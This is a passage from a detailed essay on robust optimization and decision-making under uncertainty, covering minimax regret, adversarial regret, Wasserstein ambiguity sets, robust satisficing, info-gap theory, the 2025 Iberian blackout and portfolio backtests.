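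Finding the minimax-regret plan is even harder when the underlying problem is already NP-hard. Grüne and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a plan that no alternative beats by more than a given amount in any scenario is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Their theorem covers the minimax-regret versions of the knapsack, travelling salesman and Steiner tree problems and more than 50 others. Under standard assumptions, no integer program of polynomial size can express any of these versions, so exact methods need formulations of exponential size. A company that cannot find the minimax-regret plan can still certify the regret of the plan it has.

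When the distribution is uncertain, regret can be measured against two benchmarks. *Ex-ante* regret compares a decision's expected cost with that of the best single decision for the same distribution. *Ex-post* regret compares it with the expected cost of someone who sees each outcome before deciding. In the earlier example with five equally likely demands, ordering 110 has the lowest possible average cost, 20. Its ex-ante regret under that distribution is zero, but its ex-post regret is 20. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove that even evaluating the highest ex-ante regret over a type-1 Wasserstein ball is NP-hard when the cost is a maximum of linear functions. The worst expected cost is tractable for the same functions. They also give a convex approximation that never exceeds the worst ex-post regret, and a fast exact method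 for a shop with a single product.

Regret also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. Suppose the company discovers a plan C that costs 20, 20 and 5 in the three scenarios. The lowest possible cost in scenario 3 falls from 12 to 5, so the highest regret of plan A rises to 7 and that of plan B to 8. Minimax regret now ranks A above B, even though C ranks last, with regret as high as 16. The worst-case rule still selects A. An analyst can also make a plan look good by leaving its strongest rivals out of the comparison, so a regret certificate should specify the decisions it covers.

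### The objection that regret rewards optimism

Suppose the company predicts scenario 2, and plan B costs 11 there instead of 9. Plan A is then cheaper both in the predicted scenario and in the worst one. Plan B is still the minimax-regret choice, because A's largest regret is 6, in scenario 1, while B's is only 1, in the other two scenarios.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026) argue in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that this can make minimax regret less prudent than trusting the prediction. In their main example, a company places a hub to minimize the average squared distance to its customers, and the ambiguity set is a type-1 Wasserstein ball around the predicted distribution of customers. The nominal solution is the mean of the predicted locations. Under any distribution, a hub's regret is its squared distance from that distribution's mean, so the minimax-regret hub is at the centre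 of all the possible means. Customers can live only at certain places, and this centre is some distance from the predicted mean. The minimax-regret hub therefore has a larger average squared distance than the nominal one if the prediction is right, and it also has a larger worst-case average for every radius of the ball.

If customers can live anywhere, the minimax-regret hub is the nominal hub for every radius r, and its regret is at most r². Kurtz and van Parys think minimizing worst-case regret therefore offers no additional protection. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove a similar result for strictly convex quadratic costs and balls of type 2 or higher, and conclude that it is safe to keep the nominal decision. They disagree about whether to worry about unavoidable costs. With customers anywhere, the worst-case cost is infinite wherever the company puts the hub, so r² is the only useful guarantee.

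In a later revision, Fiechtner and Blanchet answer the objection. They consider a newsvendor who buys papers for 0.10 and sells them for 2, with normal demand that has mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The best order for a sample of 1,000 demands is 116.6, while DRO with a type-2 ball of radius 10 gives an order of 111.5. The larger order earns more for most normal distributions in the ball, and where it earns less, the shortfall is much smaller than its advantage elsewhere. A missed sale costs 1.90 and an unsold paper only 0.10, so they consider it reasonable to order more as uncertainty grows. If unsold papers were the larger risk, minimizing regret would make the newsvendor more cautious.

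*Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) describes how the two approaches differ when costs are linear. As the radius grows, minimizing the worst expected cost moves the decision towards zero, while minimizing the worst expected regret moves it towards the centre of the allowed decisions. Neither is always more prudent. A borrower who would go bankrupt at a cost of 12.5 should choose plan A, whatever its regret. A fund manager whom clients compare with competitors has good reason to choose plan B.

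### Regret against the best worst case

Kurtz and van Parys developed their alternative for what they call "wild" predictions. These come from models, such as neural networks, that are usually accurate but whose provable error bounds are far too large to use. A decision that protects against every error up to the provable bound would be extremely cautious, and one that protects only against errors of typical size has no guarantee if the error is larger.

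Let U(r) be the uncertainty set of radius r around the prediction, and let v(r) be the lowest worst-case cost that any decision achieves over U(r). The *adversarial regret* of decision x at radius r is

A(x, r) = max over z in U(r) of ℓ(x, z) − v(r).

Adversarial regret compares x with the robust decision of someone who knew how large the error could be but not its direction. It never exceeds the highest ordinary regret over the same set, because a decision made with exact knowledge of the data is at least as hard to match. In the example where plan B costs 11 in the predicted scenario, suppose U(0) contains only that scenario and U(1) contains all three. Plan A's adversarial regret is then zero at both radii, and plan B's is 1 at both. The favourable scenario doesn't affect these values because it is not the worst case for either plan.

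Globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO) looks for the decision x and the smallest number α such that

A(x, r) ≤ α φ(r) for every radius r in a chosen range.

The analyst chooses the function φ. With φ = 1, the decision's worst-case cost is within α of the best possible one at every radius. With φ(r) = v(r), it is within a fixed percentage of the best possible one. With the original costs in the table, plan A has an adversarial regret of 1 at radius 0 and none at radius 1, and plan B has the reverse. If the company can split its business between the plans, an equal split has costs of 7, 9.5 and 12.5. Its adversarial regret is 0.5 at both radii, which is the lowest possible α for φ = 1.

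If the actual error is r, the decision costs at most v(r) + αφ(r). The certificate is therefore a curve, and the company does not have to pick a radius in advance. But it does not know r when it decides, so it needs some idea of how large the error could be to get a single maximum cost. The method finds the smallest possible α, but that α may still be large, which would mean that no single decision does well at every radius.

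To compute the decision, an analyst can solve the ordinary robust problem for, say, 100 radii to find v(r), then solve one larger problem with a robust constraint for each radius. The adversarial regret may exceed its limit between these radii, but Kurtz and van Parys bound the excess, which shrinks in proportion to the spacing. If the cost is linear and U(r) is an unrestricted ball, each decision's worst-case cost is a straight line in r. The adversarial regret is then convex in r, so when φ is constant or concave, the analyst needs to check only the smallest and largest radii. If the smallest radius is zero, GARO then balances the nominal cost against the worst-case cost at the largest radius.

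In the hub example, GARO chose a location whose adversarial regret is at most 0.0458 at any radius, a lower maximum than for any other location they compared. (They write that its adversarial regret is lower at every radius, but this cannot be right, since the nominal hub has none at radius zero.)

Kurtz and van Parys also ran experiments in which a buyer must acquire a set total weight of 50 kinds of items at uncertain prices. For each of three types of price distribution, they used 25 combinations of simulated problems and data sets. Each data set had 5,000 price vectors. They used 80% of these to build ellipsoids and choose decisions, and the rest to test the decisions. With normal prices, GARO gave a better trade-off between average and worst-case cost than the other methods for most choices of φ. Robust satisficing, which limits how fast the cost may rise with the prediction error, did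 about as well but was sensitive to its target. With heavy-tailed prices, GARO had nearly the lowest worst-case cost for φ = 1. When φ grew quickly, its average cost was close to the lowest but its worst-case cost was higher. GARO took about six seconds for normal prices, while the other methods took a second or less.

The comparison with minimax regret is less informative than it looks. Exact minimax regret was too hard to compute, so they used only the past price vectors inside each ellipsoid. Normal data in 50 dimensions lie far from their mean, so by my estimate—

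based on the chi-squared distribution—the two smallest ellipsoids contained none of them and the next one contained only one or two. A decision that minimizes regret for one or two price vectors will naturally do badly on new ones.

Kurtz and van Parys also criticize ordinary robust optimization because the ellipsoids that gave the best results contained none of the test prices, which they argue made the guarantees practically useless. This is too harsh when prices are normally distributed. The largest ellipsoid in their main comparison certifies a cost about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which the actual cost would exceed less than 1% of the time. Heavy-tailed prices don't offer this reassurance, so a guarantee that covers larger errors is worth more for them. None of the experiments tested a wildly wrong prediction, because the prediction was always an average of 4,000 observations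 from the same distribution as the test data.

### What a belief about the best achievable value is worth

Plan A's regret of 6 arises only in scenario 1, where the cheapest plan costs 4. An experienced manager might be confident that no plan could cost less than 8 this year. If the manager is right, scenario 1 is impossible and A's regret is at most 1.

Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, develops this idea for problems in which the goal is to maximize a value, such as revenue. Let f(x, z) be the value of decision x when the data are z. If nobody could achieve more than η, the data must lie in the smaller set

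U_η = {z in U : f(y, z) ≤ η for every decision y}.

The *nominal curve* of a decision gives its worst value over U_η for each possible η, so the manager does not have to choose a single η in advance. (Sturt uses "nominal" for the problem with the true data, not the best guess.) For large η, the curve gives the ordinary worst-case guarantee, which holds even if the belief is wrong. The curve also gives a regret certificate, since the regret is at most η minus the guaranteed value at η.

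Sturt's main theorem gives the most that such a belief can add to the best worst-case guarantee. If U is convex and f is convex in the data, the maximum improvement equals the minimax gap:

min over z of max over x of f(x, z) − max over x of min over z of f(x, z).

The first term is the best value a decision maker could achieve if the data were as unfavourable as possible but known in advance. The second is the ordinary robust guarantee. Suppose an investor must bet on a price rising (x = 1) or falling (x = −1) and earns xz, where the price change z is between −1 and 1. Either bet can lose 1. With hindsight the investor could always earn |z|, so the belief that nobody could earn more than 0.2 limits both |z| and the investor's possible loss to 0.2. The strongest possible belief, η = 0, raises the guarantee from −1 to 0, and this increase of 1 is the minimax gap.

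Let η be the smallest value for which U_η is not empty. The best achievable value for every z in U_η is then exactly η, and the theorem is that a single decision achieves η for all of them. Suppose no decision did. Then there would be a finite list of points in U_η such that every decision has a value below η for at least one of them. The average of these points is also in U_η, because the set is convex, so some decision achieves η there. But f is convex in the data, so that decision's value at the average is at most the average of its values at the points, which is below η, a contradiction.

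It matters that the set of possible price changes is convex. If the price could only change by exactly −1 or 1, the best achievable value would always be 1, so the belief would rule nothing out, even though the minimax gap would be 2. The belief also adds nothing when there is no gap, as in most problems where the decision maker can divide resources freely and the value is linear. It is most useful for choices between whole alternatives, such as routes or product ranges.

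Sturt gives an invented example of a store with four products priced at $2, $10, $31 and $40. The store has tried two assortments. When it offered the $10 and $31 products, half of the customers bought each, so the average revenue per customer was $20.50. When it offered the $2, $31 and $40 products, half bought the $2 product and half bought the $40 product, for an average of $21. The uncertainty set contains every model that fits these sales and gives each customer a fixed ranking of the products. No new assortment earns an average of more than $21 under all of these models.

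Offering the $10, $31 and $40 products earns at least $20.50, so switching to these products loses at most 2.4%. The guarantee improves if the best achievable revenue is limited.

| Best achievable revenue is at most | Guaranteed revenue of the new assortment | Change from $21 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 (no belief needed) | $20.50 | −2.4% |
| $33.78 | $21.00 | 0 |
| $30 | $22.10 | +5.2% |
| $23.88 | $23.88 | +13.7% |

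The company's head office may believe that the store manager knows the local customers and chose sensible assortments in the past. If the best of those assortments earned within about 38% of the best achievable revenue, the new assortment is at least as good. The old assortment must have earned at least 12% less than the best achievable revenue, though, because every model that fits the sales data puts that revenue at $23.88 or more. The manager may have had another goal, such as market share, in which case the past choices are weak evidence of the best achievable revenue.

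Sturt's other experiment uses 20 random road networks and a budget set that allows delays on up to three roads. The belief is that even the best route will be slow, as a dispatcher might expect during a flood. Such a belief could improve the guarantee in 19 of the networks. On average, the robust route's worst-case travel time was 1.39 times the guarantee under the strongest possible belief.

In six of the networks, believing that the best route is even slightly slower than normal improved the guarantee. In the worst case for the robust route, all the delays fall on that route and a route that is fastest in normal conditions stays completely clear. A dispatcher who expects flooding to slow every route, even slightly, can rule this case out.

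The certificate then also depends on the belief, which the data behind the uncertainty set may be unable to confirm. For a manager who wants to rely on a particular η, Sturt gives a version of the method that limits how much the guarantee falls if the belief is wrong. The manager chooses a number λ, and the guarantee falls by at most λ dollars for each dollar by which the best achievable value exceeds η. A smaller λ gives more protection against a wrong belief but a lower guarantee if the belief is right.

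## Testing the guarantee outside its set

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski hold the decision maker responsible only when the true data lie in the uncertainty set. This keeps the certificate precise, but whoever relies on the decision bears the consequences even when the data fall outside the set. If the data fall slightly outside it, the loss may exceed the certified bound by a little or a lot, and the certificate alone does not show which.

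### Guarantees that fail just outside the set

Suppose a seller has one item and knows only that the median buyer values it at $100, so at least half of all buyers would pay $100 or more. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that a price of exactly $100 gives the best possible guarantee, an average revenue of $50 per buyer. In the worst case, half of the buyers value the item at nothing and the other half at exactly $100. But if the true median is one cent lower, the other half may value the item at only $99.99. Nobody would then buy at $100, so the guaranteed revenue falls to zero.

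Ball and Kattwinkel propose testing the guarantee on sequences of distributions that approach the ambiguity set. The guarantee passes if, along every such sequence, any shortfall of the expected payoff below the guaranteed amount shrinks to zero. Two distributions are close if moving most of the probability a short way, and at most a little of it a long way, turns one into the other.

A guarantee can fail the test only if the payoff jumps somewhere, as it does when a buyer decides not to buy, a machine shuts down at a limit, or a shipment needs one more truck. The newsvendor's cost has no jumps. If demand moves by one unit on average from some distribution in the chi-squared ball, the certified cost of ordering 110 rises from 30 to at most 34.

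The trouble often comes from how analysts find these designs. They look for a design and a worst-case distribution that are best responses to each other, and that distribution may put all its probability on only a few points. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that in a broad class of selling problems, every positive guarantee found this way fails the test. The best design charges some type of buyer the most that type will pay, so buyers who value the item slightly less refuse the offer.

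They find similar failures in published models of persuasion, delegation and contracts. In one model, an employer pays an agent to search for a good outcome, and the employer's profit drops to zero if searching costs the agent slightly more than assumed. A well-known result on contracts that pay a fixed share of output passes the test. These are prominent examples, not a random sample, so they do not show how common the failure is.

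To repair the guarantee, the designer adds every distribution within a small distance of the original set and then designs for the larger set. For the $100 item, suppose buyers' valuations may differ from a distribution in the original set by up to δ dollars on average, measured by the type-1 Wasserstein distance. At a price of p, the adversary can prevent a sale only by lowering a valuation from at least $100 to below p. Each prevented sale requires a change of at least 100 − p dollars, so the adversary can prevent sales to at most a fraction δ/(100 − p) of the buyers. The guaranteed revenue is therefore p × (0.5 − δ/(100 − p)), or zero if that is negative.

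| Price | Guarantee if the median is exactly $100 | With an average error of $0.50 | With an average error of $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50.00 | $0 | $0 |
| $99 | $49.50 | $0 | $0 |
| $90 | $45.00 | $40.50 | $27.00 |
| $80 | $40.00 | $38.00 | $32.00 |

For an average error of $0.50, the best fixed price is $90. The larger set also has a boundary, but each price's guarantee now changes gradually with the size of the allowance, so an error slightly larger than expected weakens the guarantee only slightly.

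Ball and Kattwinkel repair a pricing design for a seller who knows that valuations lie between $50 and $100 and wants to limit regret, the revenue lost compared with charging each buyer their full valuation. The original design charges exactly $50 with probability 31% and otherwise a random higher price, which keeps expected regret below $34.66. But a buyer with a valuation of $49.99 never buys, so the regret jumps to $49.99. With an allowance of about 53 cents or more, the repaired design spreads the 31% over prices from about $43 to $50. Expected regret is then at most $35.78 for valuations in the original range, 3% above the original bound, and rises by at most $1 for every dollar by which a valuation lies outside that range.

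### Guarantees that weaken with distance

In the example with five recorded demands, the type-1 Wasserstein certificate for ordering 110 is 20 + 4 × radius. The proof holds for every radius, so the expected cost is at most 20 + 4 × the true distribution's distance from the data, however large that distance is. An analyst who reports only the value at radius 5, which is 40, omits this general bound.

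Any certificate for a type-1 ball extends in a similar way. Let t be the certified cost for radius r, and let c be the average cost on the data. Take a distribution P at distance r + δ and mix it with the data, giving P a weight of r/(r + δ). The mixture lies in the ball, because moving only that share of the probability takes only that share of the distance. Its expected cost is therefore at most t, and solving for the expected cost under P gives

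E_P[ℓ] ≤ t + (δ/r)(t − c).

With t = 40, c = 20 and r = 5, this equals 40 + 4δ, as before. Ball and Kattwinkel use such mixtures to prove that guarantees over Wasserstein balls always pass their test. The argument also works for KL and chi-squared balls, but only for distributions on the demands the shop has already seen.

A bound for every distance also gives several probability statements at once. If the distance is at most 5 with 90% probability and at most 10 with 99% probability, the expected cost is at most 40 with 90% probability and at most 60 with 99% probability. Kurtz and van Parys point out that NASA encourages engineers to report a whole curve of this kind and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires three levels. A robust decision designed for one radius can have a very high worst-case cost at larger radii.

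Analysts can build a limit on this deterioration into the model. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, give the example of a communication network. Building one that handles an exceptional surge as quickly as everyday traffic would be too expensive, but losing the surge completely would also be unacceptable. They therefore treat the uncertainty set as the normal range of the data and require that

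violation of the constraint ≤ α × distance from the normal range

for all physically possible data. The 2009 book by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski calls this the globalized robust counterpart. With α = 0, the constraint must hold for all possible data. As α grows, the requirement approaches ordinary robust optimization.

For linear constraints, the book proves that this requirement is equivalent to two ordinary robust constraints: the original constraint must hold throughout the normal range, and its left side must rise by at most α for each unit of movement in any possible direction. Dual multipliers can certify that both hold.

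In the workshop with 100 hours of machine time, the plan to make 10 units of each product is safe for a budget of Γ = 1. Suppose the normal range is that budget set, and distance from it is the sum of the changes in ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃. The swings are 5, 10 and 10 hours, so the plan needs at most 100 + 10 × distance hours. If the second and third products both take their longest times, the distance is 1 and the plan needs 110 hours. A manager who wants to lower α, the extra hours allowed per unit of distance, from 10 to 8 has to cut those two products to 8 units each. This kind of guarantee makes sense only if the workshop can buy overtime, because a plan that needs 110 hours fails if the workshop must close after 100.

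*Robust satisficing* starts from an acceptable cost instead of a normal range. Long, Sim and Zhou developed the approach in *Robust Satisficing*. The decision maker sets a target τ, somewhat above the lowest average cost on the data, and looks for the decision x with the smallest α such that

E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] ≤ τ + α × distance from P to the data, for every P.

Suppose the shop knows that demand cannot exceed 130 and accepts a target of 24. The smallest possible α is 2, and any order from 118 to 124 achieves it, so the expected cost is at most 24 + 2 × distance. The bound for ordering 110 is 20 + 4 × distance, which is lower only when the distance is less than 2.

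Kurtz and van Parys object that satisficing often amounts to robust optimization. They prove that under standard convexity conditions, at least one satisficing decision is also robust for some radius. In their hub example, a target 4% above the lowest predicted cost gave the same location as a radius of 0.1. Likewise, the shop's orders from 118 to 124 all have the lowest possible certified cost, 28, for a ball of radius 2.

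This is a good reason not to expect better decisions from satisficing, but it does not affect the guarantee. The shop still gets a bound for every distance, and a manager may find it easier to name an acceptable cost than a Wasserstein radius. A more serious problem is that the required α may not exist. In the hub example where customers can be anywhere, the worst-case cost is infinite for every radius above zero, so no straight line can bound it. The method of Kurtz and van Parys, which limits adversarial regret, allows the bound to grow nonlinearly.

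### Finding the smallest change that breaks a decision

An analyst can fix the decision and ask how large the set can become before the decision fails, instead of choosing a set and computing the worst cost. This works for any plan, including one from an ordinary solver or a manager's spreadsheet.

For a linear constraint, one division gives the size of error at which a plan breaks. The workshop's plan needs 90 hours on the best guess, which leaves 10 hours to spare. If all three products run late in proportion to their swings, which add up to 25 hours, the plan breaks at 10/25 = 40% of the swings. If the errors lie in a ball, it breaks at a radius of 10/15 = 0.67, where 15 is the square root of the sum of the squared swings. Making two fewer units of the third product roughly doubles both numbers, to 78% and 1.31. At the nominal solution of PILOT4, the radius is zero because constraint 372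 has nothing to spare.

Hu (2026), in *Position Paper*, argues that solvers should attach a report of this kind to every plan that includes whole-number decisions. Its summary would contain

- a proven lower bound on the size of error the plan can tolerate,
- an estimate of the probability of failure under a stated distribution of errors,
- the smallest error found that breaks the plan, and
- one to three alternative plans that are nearly as good.

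If the calculations are exact, the tolerated error and the smallest breaking error are equal. In large problems the calculations may be inexact, and the true breaking point then lies between the two. A wide gap means the analyst needs a stronger proof or a better search. The estimated probability is no more reliable than the stated distribution it is based on.

A plan can also remain feasible but become a poor choice. Hu therefore defines a second radius, within which the plan is feasible and its regret, the extra cost compared with the best plan for the same data, is at most ε. Proving this is usually much harder than proving feasibility, because it requires showing that no combination of whole-number decisions is more than ε cheaper for any data in the ball.

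Hu relates the feasibility radius to the *radius of robust feasibility*, a term mathematicians usually use for the size of the largest uncertainty set for which *some* decision is safe. Comparing the two helps a company decide what to change. If its current plan tolerates errors of 2% and another could tolerate 10%, the company should consider switching plans. If no plan tolerates more than 2%, the company needs better data or more capacity.

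Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty, uses the breaking point to choose between decisions. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable outcome, surrounds the best guess with a family of growing sets, and picks the decision that remains acceptable for the largest set. The robust problem instead fixes the size of the set and minimizes the worst cost. If the best worst-case cost is continuous and strictly increasing in the size of the set, the info-gap decision also solves the robust problem for the set size at its breaking point.

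The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this radius measures robustness only near the best guess, which may be far from the truth when uncertainty is severe. Suppose a farmer expects 100 mm of rain. Crop A gives an acceptable harvest with 60 to 140 mm, and crop B with 70 to 400 mm. Crop A has a radius of 40 mm and crop B only 30 mm, so A is the better choice under info-gap theory. But if rainfall could be anywhere from 50 to 400 mm, B gives an acceptable harvest over most of that range and A over less than a quarter of it.

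I think Sniedovich's objection is decisive when nothing is known about the size of the error. Defenders can reply that the sets may grow without limit and that the theory includes no claim that the truth is nearby. But crop A fails at 141 mm, and growing the sets further does not change the ranking.

This argument is much weaker when past forecasts show how large the error usually is. If rainfall has stayed within 35 mm of the forecast for 30 years, crop A's extra 10 mm of tolerance on the dry side is a real advantage.

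Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation take a different approach, also called robust satisficing. They developed tools for finding policies that do acceptably well across a wide range of possible futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) assesses whether robust satisficing is a sound rule for decisions under deep uncertainty. Considering many futures avoids focusing on a single best guess. But if analysts rank policies by the number of futures in which they succeed, the ranking depends on which futures they include, and counting those futures equally is much like giving them equal probabilities.

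### When the structure of the model is wrong

All of these methods measure how far the true numbers are from the assumed ones, but they cannot measure the distance to something the model leaves out.

Suppose the workshop has a packing station that can handle only 25 units. The plan to make 30 units then fails even if every machine time is as predicted. The breaking point of 40% is correct for the model, but the real plan has no tolerance at all. A missing variable can also make the plan fail, for example if the machines slow down when the room is hot and the model omits temperature. If an objective is missing, the plan may work as certified but still be a bad one because it meets every order by wearing out the machines.

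A safety margin, such as the extra thickness of a bridge's parts, helps with a structural error in the model if the neglected effect acts like an additional load. It may not help against a different kind of effect, such as wind that makes the bridge oscillate. The analyst can also include several forms of model in the set, but only forms that someone has thought of. In the earlier dose example, adding a curve that falls to zero at the maximum dose would have revealed the danger, which no range of slopes could do.

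Electricity grid operators commonly follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component, such as a line or a power plant. This is in effect a budget set with Γ = 1, so it doesn't guarantee that the grid will survive losing two components at once. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single losses to check and 499,500 possible pairs.

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's final report, which attributes the blackout to a combination of many factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone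 for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that this was the first blackout of its kind to result from excessive voltage.

Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain-Portugal blackout* reports that the blackout happened on a typical spring day, with solar output similar to previous days and wind output within its recent range. A larger uncertainty set for solar and wind output would therefore not have addressed the main problem.

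The grid's last line of defence was designed for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. Automatic systems then disconnect some customers to restore the balance. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that these systems activated in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop the blackout, because the voltage was too high. Disconnecting customers tends to push the voltage up further.

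The causes that ENTSO-E lists describe a chain of disconnections. They do not establish whether the grid met the N−1 rule that day, because a grid that can survive any single loss may not survive many. An analyst also cannot treat the losses in such a chain as independent, because high voltage can trigger the protection systems of many generators at once. Preliminary findings attributed some of the early disconnections to protection triggered by high voltage, although the cause of most was still unknown at the time.

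Checking more combinations of losses would help only if the model included voltage. A common simplified model of power flow assumes that voltage is at its normal level everywhere. It is useful for finding overloaded lines, but it could not predict an overvoltage even if the analyst checked all 499,500 pairs. The panel's list points to gaps in voltage control, not to operators relying on such a model, so the blackout illustrates a mismatched defence more than a faulty calculation.

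The right fix depends on what caused the outage. Euronews (2026) reports that the outage raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy, and that the government and some experts rejected those doubts. If the cause had been an unexpected shortage of sun or wind, the natural response would have been larger generation reserves. But the panel called the inability to control overvoltage a key factor, though not the only one. Extra reserves would fix that problem only if the plants providing them also helped to control the voltage.

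## How robust decisions have performed on new data

Researchers test robust decisions on data that was not used to choose them. They either simulate new cases from a distribution they specify or move forward in time through historical records. In a simulation they know the true expected cost, so the simulations below can measure both how well a decision performs and how reliably its certified bound holds. Historical records contain real changes in conditions, but they show only the costs that occurred, not the expected cost that a DRO certificate bounds, so most tests on them measure only performance.

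### Simulated portfolios

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated a market with ten assets, whose average yearly returns rise from 3% for the safest to 30% for the riskiest. The investor's objective combines a high average return with a low average loss in the worst 20% of years, and gives the loss ten times as much weight. The researchers drew 200 data sets of each of three lengths (30, 300 and 3,000 years) and used a type-1 Wasserstein ball to choose a portfolio for each data set. They then calculated the objective for each portfolio under the market's true distribution.

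As the radius grew, the average cost on new data first fell and then rose. The certificate's reliability never fell, and it climbed steeply towards 100% near the radius with the lowest cost. Increasing the radius up to that point therefore improved both the portfolio and its certificate, while increasing it further raised the average cost for little gain in reliability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove that it must happen.

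Finding the best radius requires the true distribution, so the experiments also tested radii that an investor could choose from the data. When the radius was chosen by holding out a fifth of the data or by cross-validation, the robust portfolios still tended to perform better on new data than the nominal ones. They also tended to beat portfolios from another DRO method, whose ambiguity set comes from a statistical test. The nominal portfolios did much worse on new data than on the data used to choose them, especially when data were scarce. Cross-validation gave much more reliable certificates than a single held-out fifth, but choosing a radius for performance could still make the certificates less reliable.

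They then chose the radius for reliability instead, taking the smallest one whose certificate held in at least 90% of 50 resamples of each data set. For each resample, they computed a portfolio and certificate and tested them on the observations left out. On new data, the certificates held noticeably more often than the 90% target. Adding a fixed margin to the nominal portfolio's estimated cost, tuned in the same way, gave a bound that held close to 90% of the time. The reason to switch to the robust portfolio is therefore its lower cost on new data, since an investor who only wants a reliable bound can keep the nominal portfolio and add a margin to its estimated cost.

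Hsieh and Gan found a similar pattern in a simulation with ten assets and 10, 100 or 500 days of data. Over 500 runs, average growth on new data was highest at an intermediate radius, while reliability rose with both the radius and the amount of data. But they counted a certificate as correct even if growth was up to 0.001 a day below the computed value, to allow for the error of their tangent lines. The errors in their other tests were much smaller, so this allowance was probably much larger than needed. They also estimated the true growth from only 1,000 test days, which gives a standard error of about 0.001 a day for the most volatile asset, as large as the allowance.

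Robustness can help a lot when there are more assets than observations. Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein penalisation as an endogenous breadth constraint in penalised mean-variance portfolio selection*, simulated 255 assets with 60 days of data and measured each portfolio's regret, the shortfall from the best achievable combination of return and risk. The table gives the median regret over 300 runs as a percentage of that best value. A regret above 100% means the portfolio did worse than holding cash at zero interest.

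| Portfolio | Median regret |
|---|---|
| Exact robust portfolio | 83% |
| Equal weights | 91% |
| Simplified robust portfolio, large radius | 296% |
| Simplified robust portfolio, radius chosen on validation data | 471% |
| Nominal portfolio | 548% |

The simplified version subtracts a robustness penalty from the nominal objective instead of solving the full worst-case problem. Choosing its radius on validation data gave worse results than using a large radius, so cross-validation is not always a safe default. The exact robust portfolio did far better than the nominal one but only slightly better than equal weights, which require no data. A minimum-variance portfolio that was equally diversified did just as well.

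### Portfolios on market data

Hsieh and Gan's test with 475 stocks and a risk-free asset shows how much the choice of radius matters. The table covers 2021 to 2025, and the first six portfolios are rebalanced monthly.

| Portfolio | Total return | Yearly volatility | Largest fall from a peak | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 518% | 46% | 38% | 0.95 |
| Robust, radius 0.0001 | 477% | 45% | 38% | 0.93 |
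| Robust, radius 0.001 | 281% | 43% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Robust, radius 0.01 | 364% | 29% | 27% | 1.11 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 110% | 19% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Robust, radius 1 | 81% | 16% | 20% | 0.63 |
| Equal weights | 83% | 16% | 20% | 0.63 |
| S&P 500 fund | 98% | 17% | 25% | 0.70 |

Only one of the five radii gave a higher Sharpe ratio than the nominal portfolio. An investor who had chosen a radius of 0.001 or 0.1 in advance would have concluded that robustness hurts. The lead of 0.16 at the best radius is also about what luck would produce. A Sharpe ratio estimated from five years of returns has a standard error of about 0.45. If six portfolios were equally good and their returns had a correlation of 0.9, the best of five would beat the sixth by about 0.16 on average. The fall in volatility is much better established, because five years of daily returns measure volatility accurately.

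Chen tested robust portfolios on 255 Chinese stocks between March 2018 and January 2024, in 14 overlapping samples. Every five days, the method chose a portfolio from the previous 60 days of returns. Its objective was

average return − 10 × variance − √δ × ‖w‖,

where δ sets the amount of robustness, w lists the share of money in each stock, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared shares. The inverse of that sum is the effective number of holdings. It equals 50 for money spread equally over 50 stocks, and it is lower if a few stocks dominate.

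The penalty depends only on how the money is spread, so the robust portfolio has the best nominal objective of all portfolios that are at least as diversified. If another of these portfolios had a better nominal objective, its penalty would be no larger, so its total objective would also be better and the robust portfolio would not be optimal. An investor could therefore get the same portfolio without an ambiguity set, by requiring the right effective number of holdings.

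Whether robustness seemed to help on new data depended on the benchmark. At the smallest δ, the robust portfolio earned a median of 29.8 basis points a day more than equal weights (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), but 0.6 less than the ordinary nominal portfolio. At a larger δ, it earned 5.3 less than the nominal portfolio, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the 14 samples. Averages do not show whether the robust portfolio reduced risk enough to justify its lower return, but the large gain over equal weights clearly did not come from robustness.

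The robust portfolio's gain over equal weights also varied between periods. From March 2018 to October 2020 it was 50 basis points a day, far more than any investor could expect to earn regularly. From June 2021 to January 2024 the robust portfolio earned about 5 basis points a day less than equal weights, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a second test, on six of the samples, Chen asked whether a simple diversification rule could replace the penalty. The rule required as much diversification as the robust portfolio had in earlier periods, so it used no future information. At the smaller of two values of δ, the rule recovered about five sixths of the robust portfolio's gain over equal weights, and at the larger, Chen's figures imply about three quarters. A fixed target of 20 to 50 effective holdings recovered much less, partly because the robust portfolio was more concentrated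 than that. The remaining advantage of 7 to 11 basis points a day suggests that adapting diversification to recent data had some value in this sample.

These results apply to the simplified penalty. Chen also solved the exact robust problem and a version that uses the penalty only to set a minimum return. With the same δ, the simplified version held about seven effective stocks and beat equal weights by 46 basis points a day. The exact version held 31 and beat them by 11, and the minimum-return version held only about one and beat them by 58. More concentrated portfolios gained more, which probably reflects the period more than the methods. A report that a "Wasserstein robust portfolio" did well is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which version it used.

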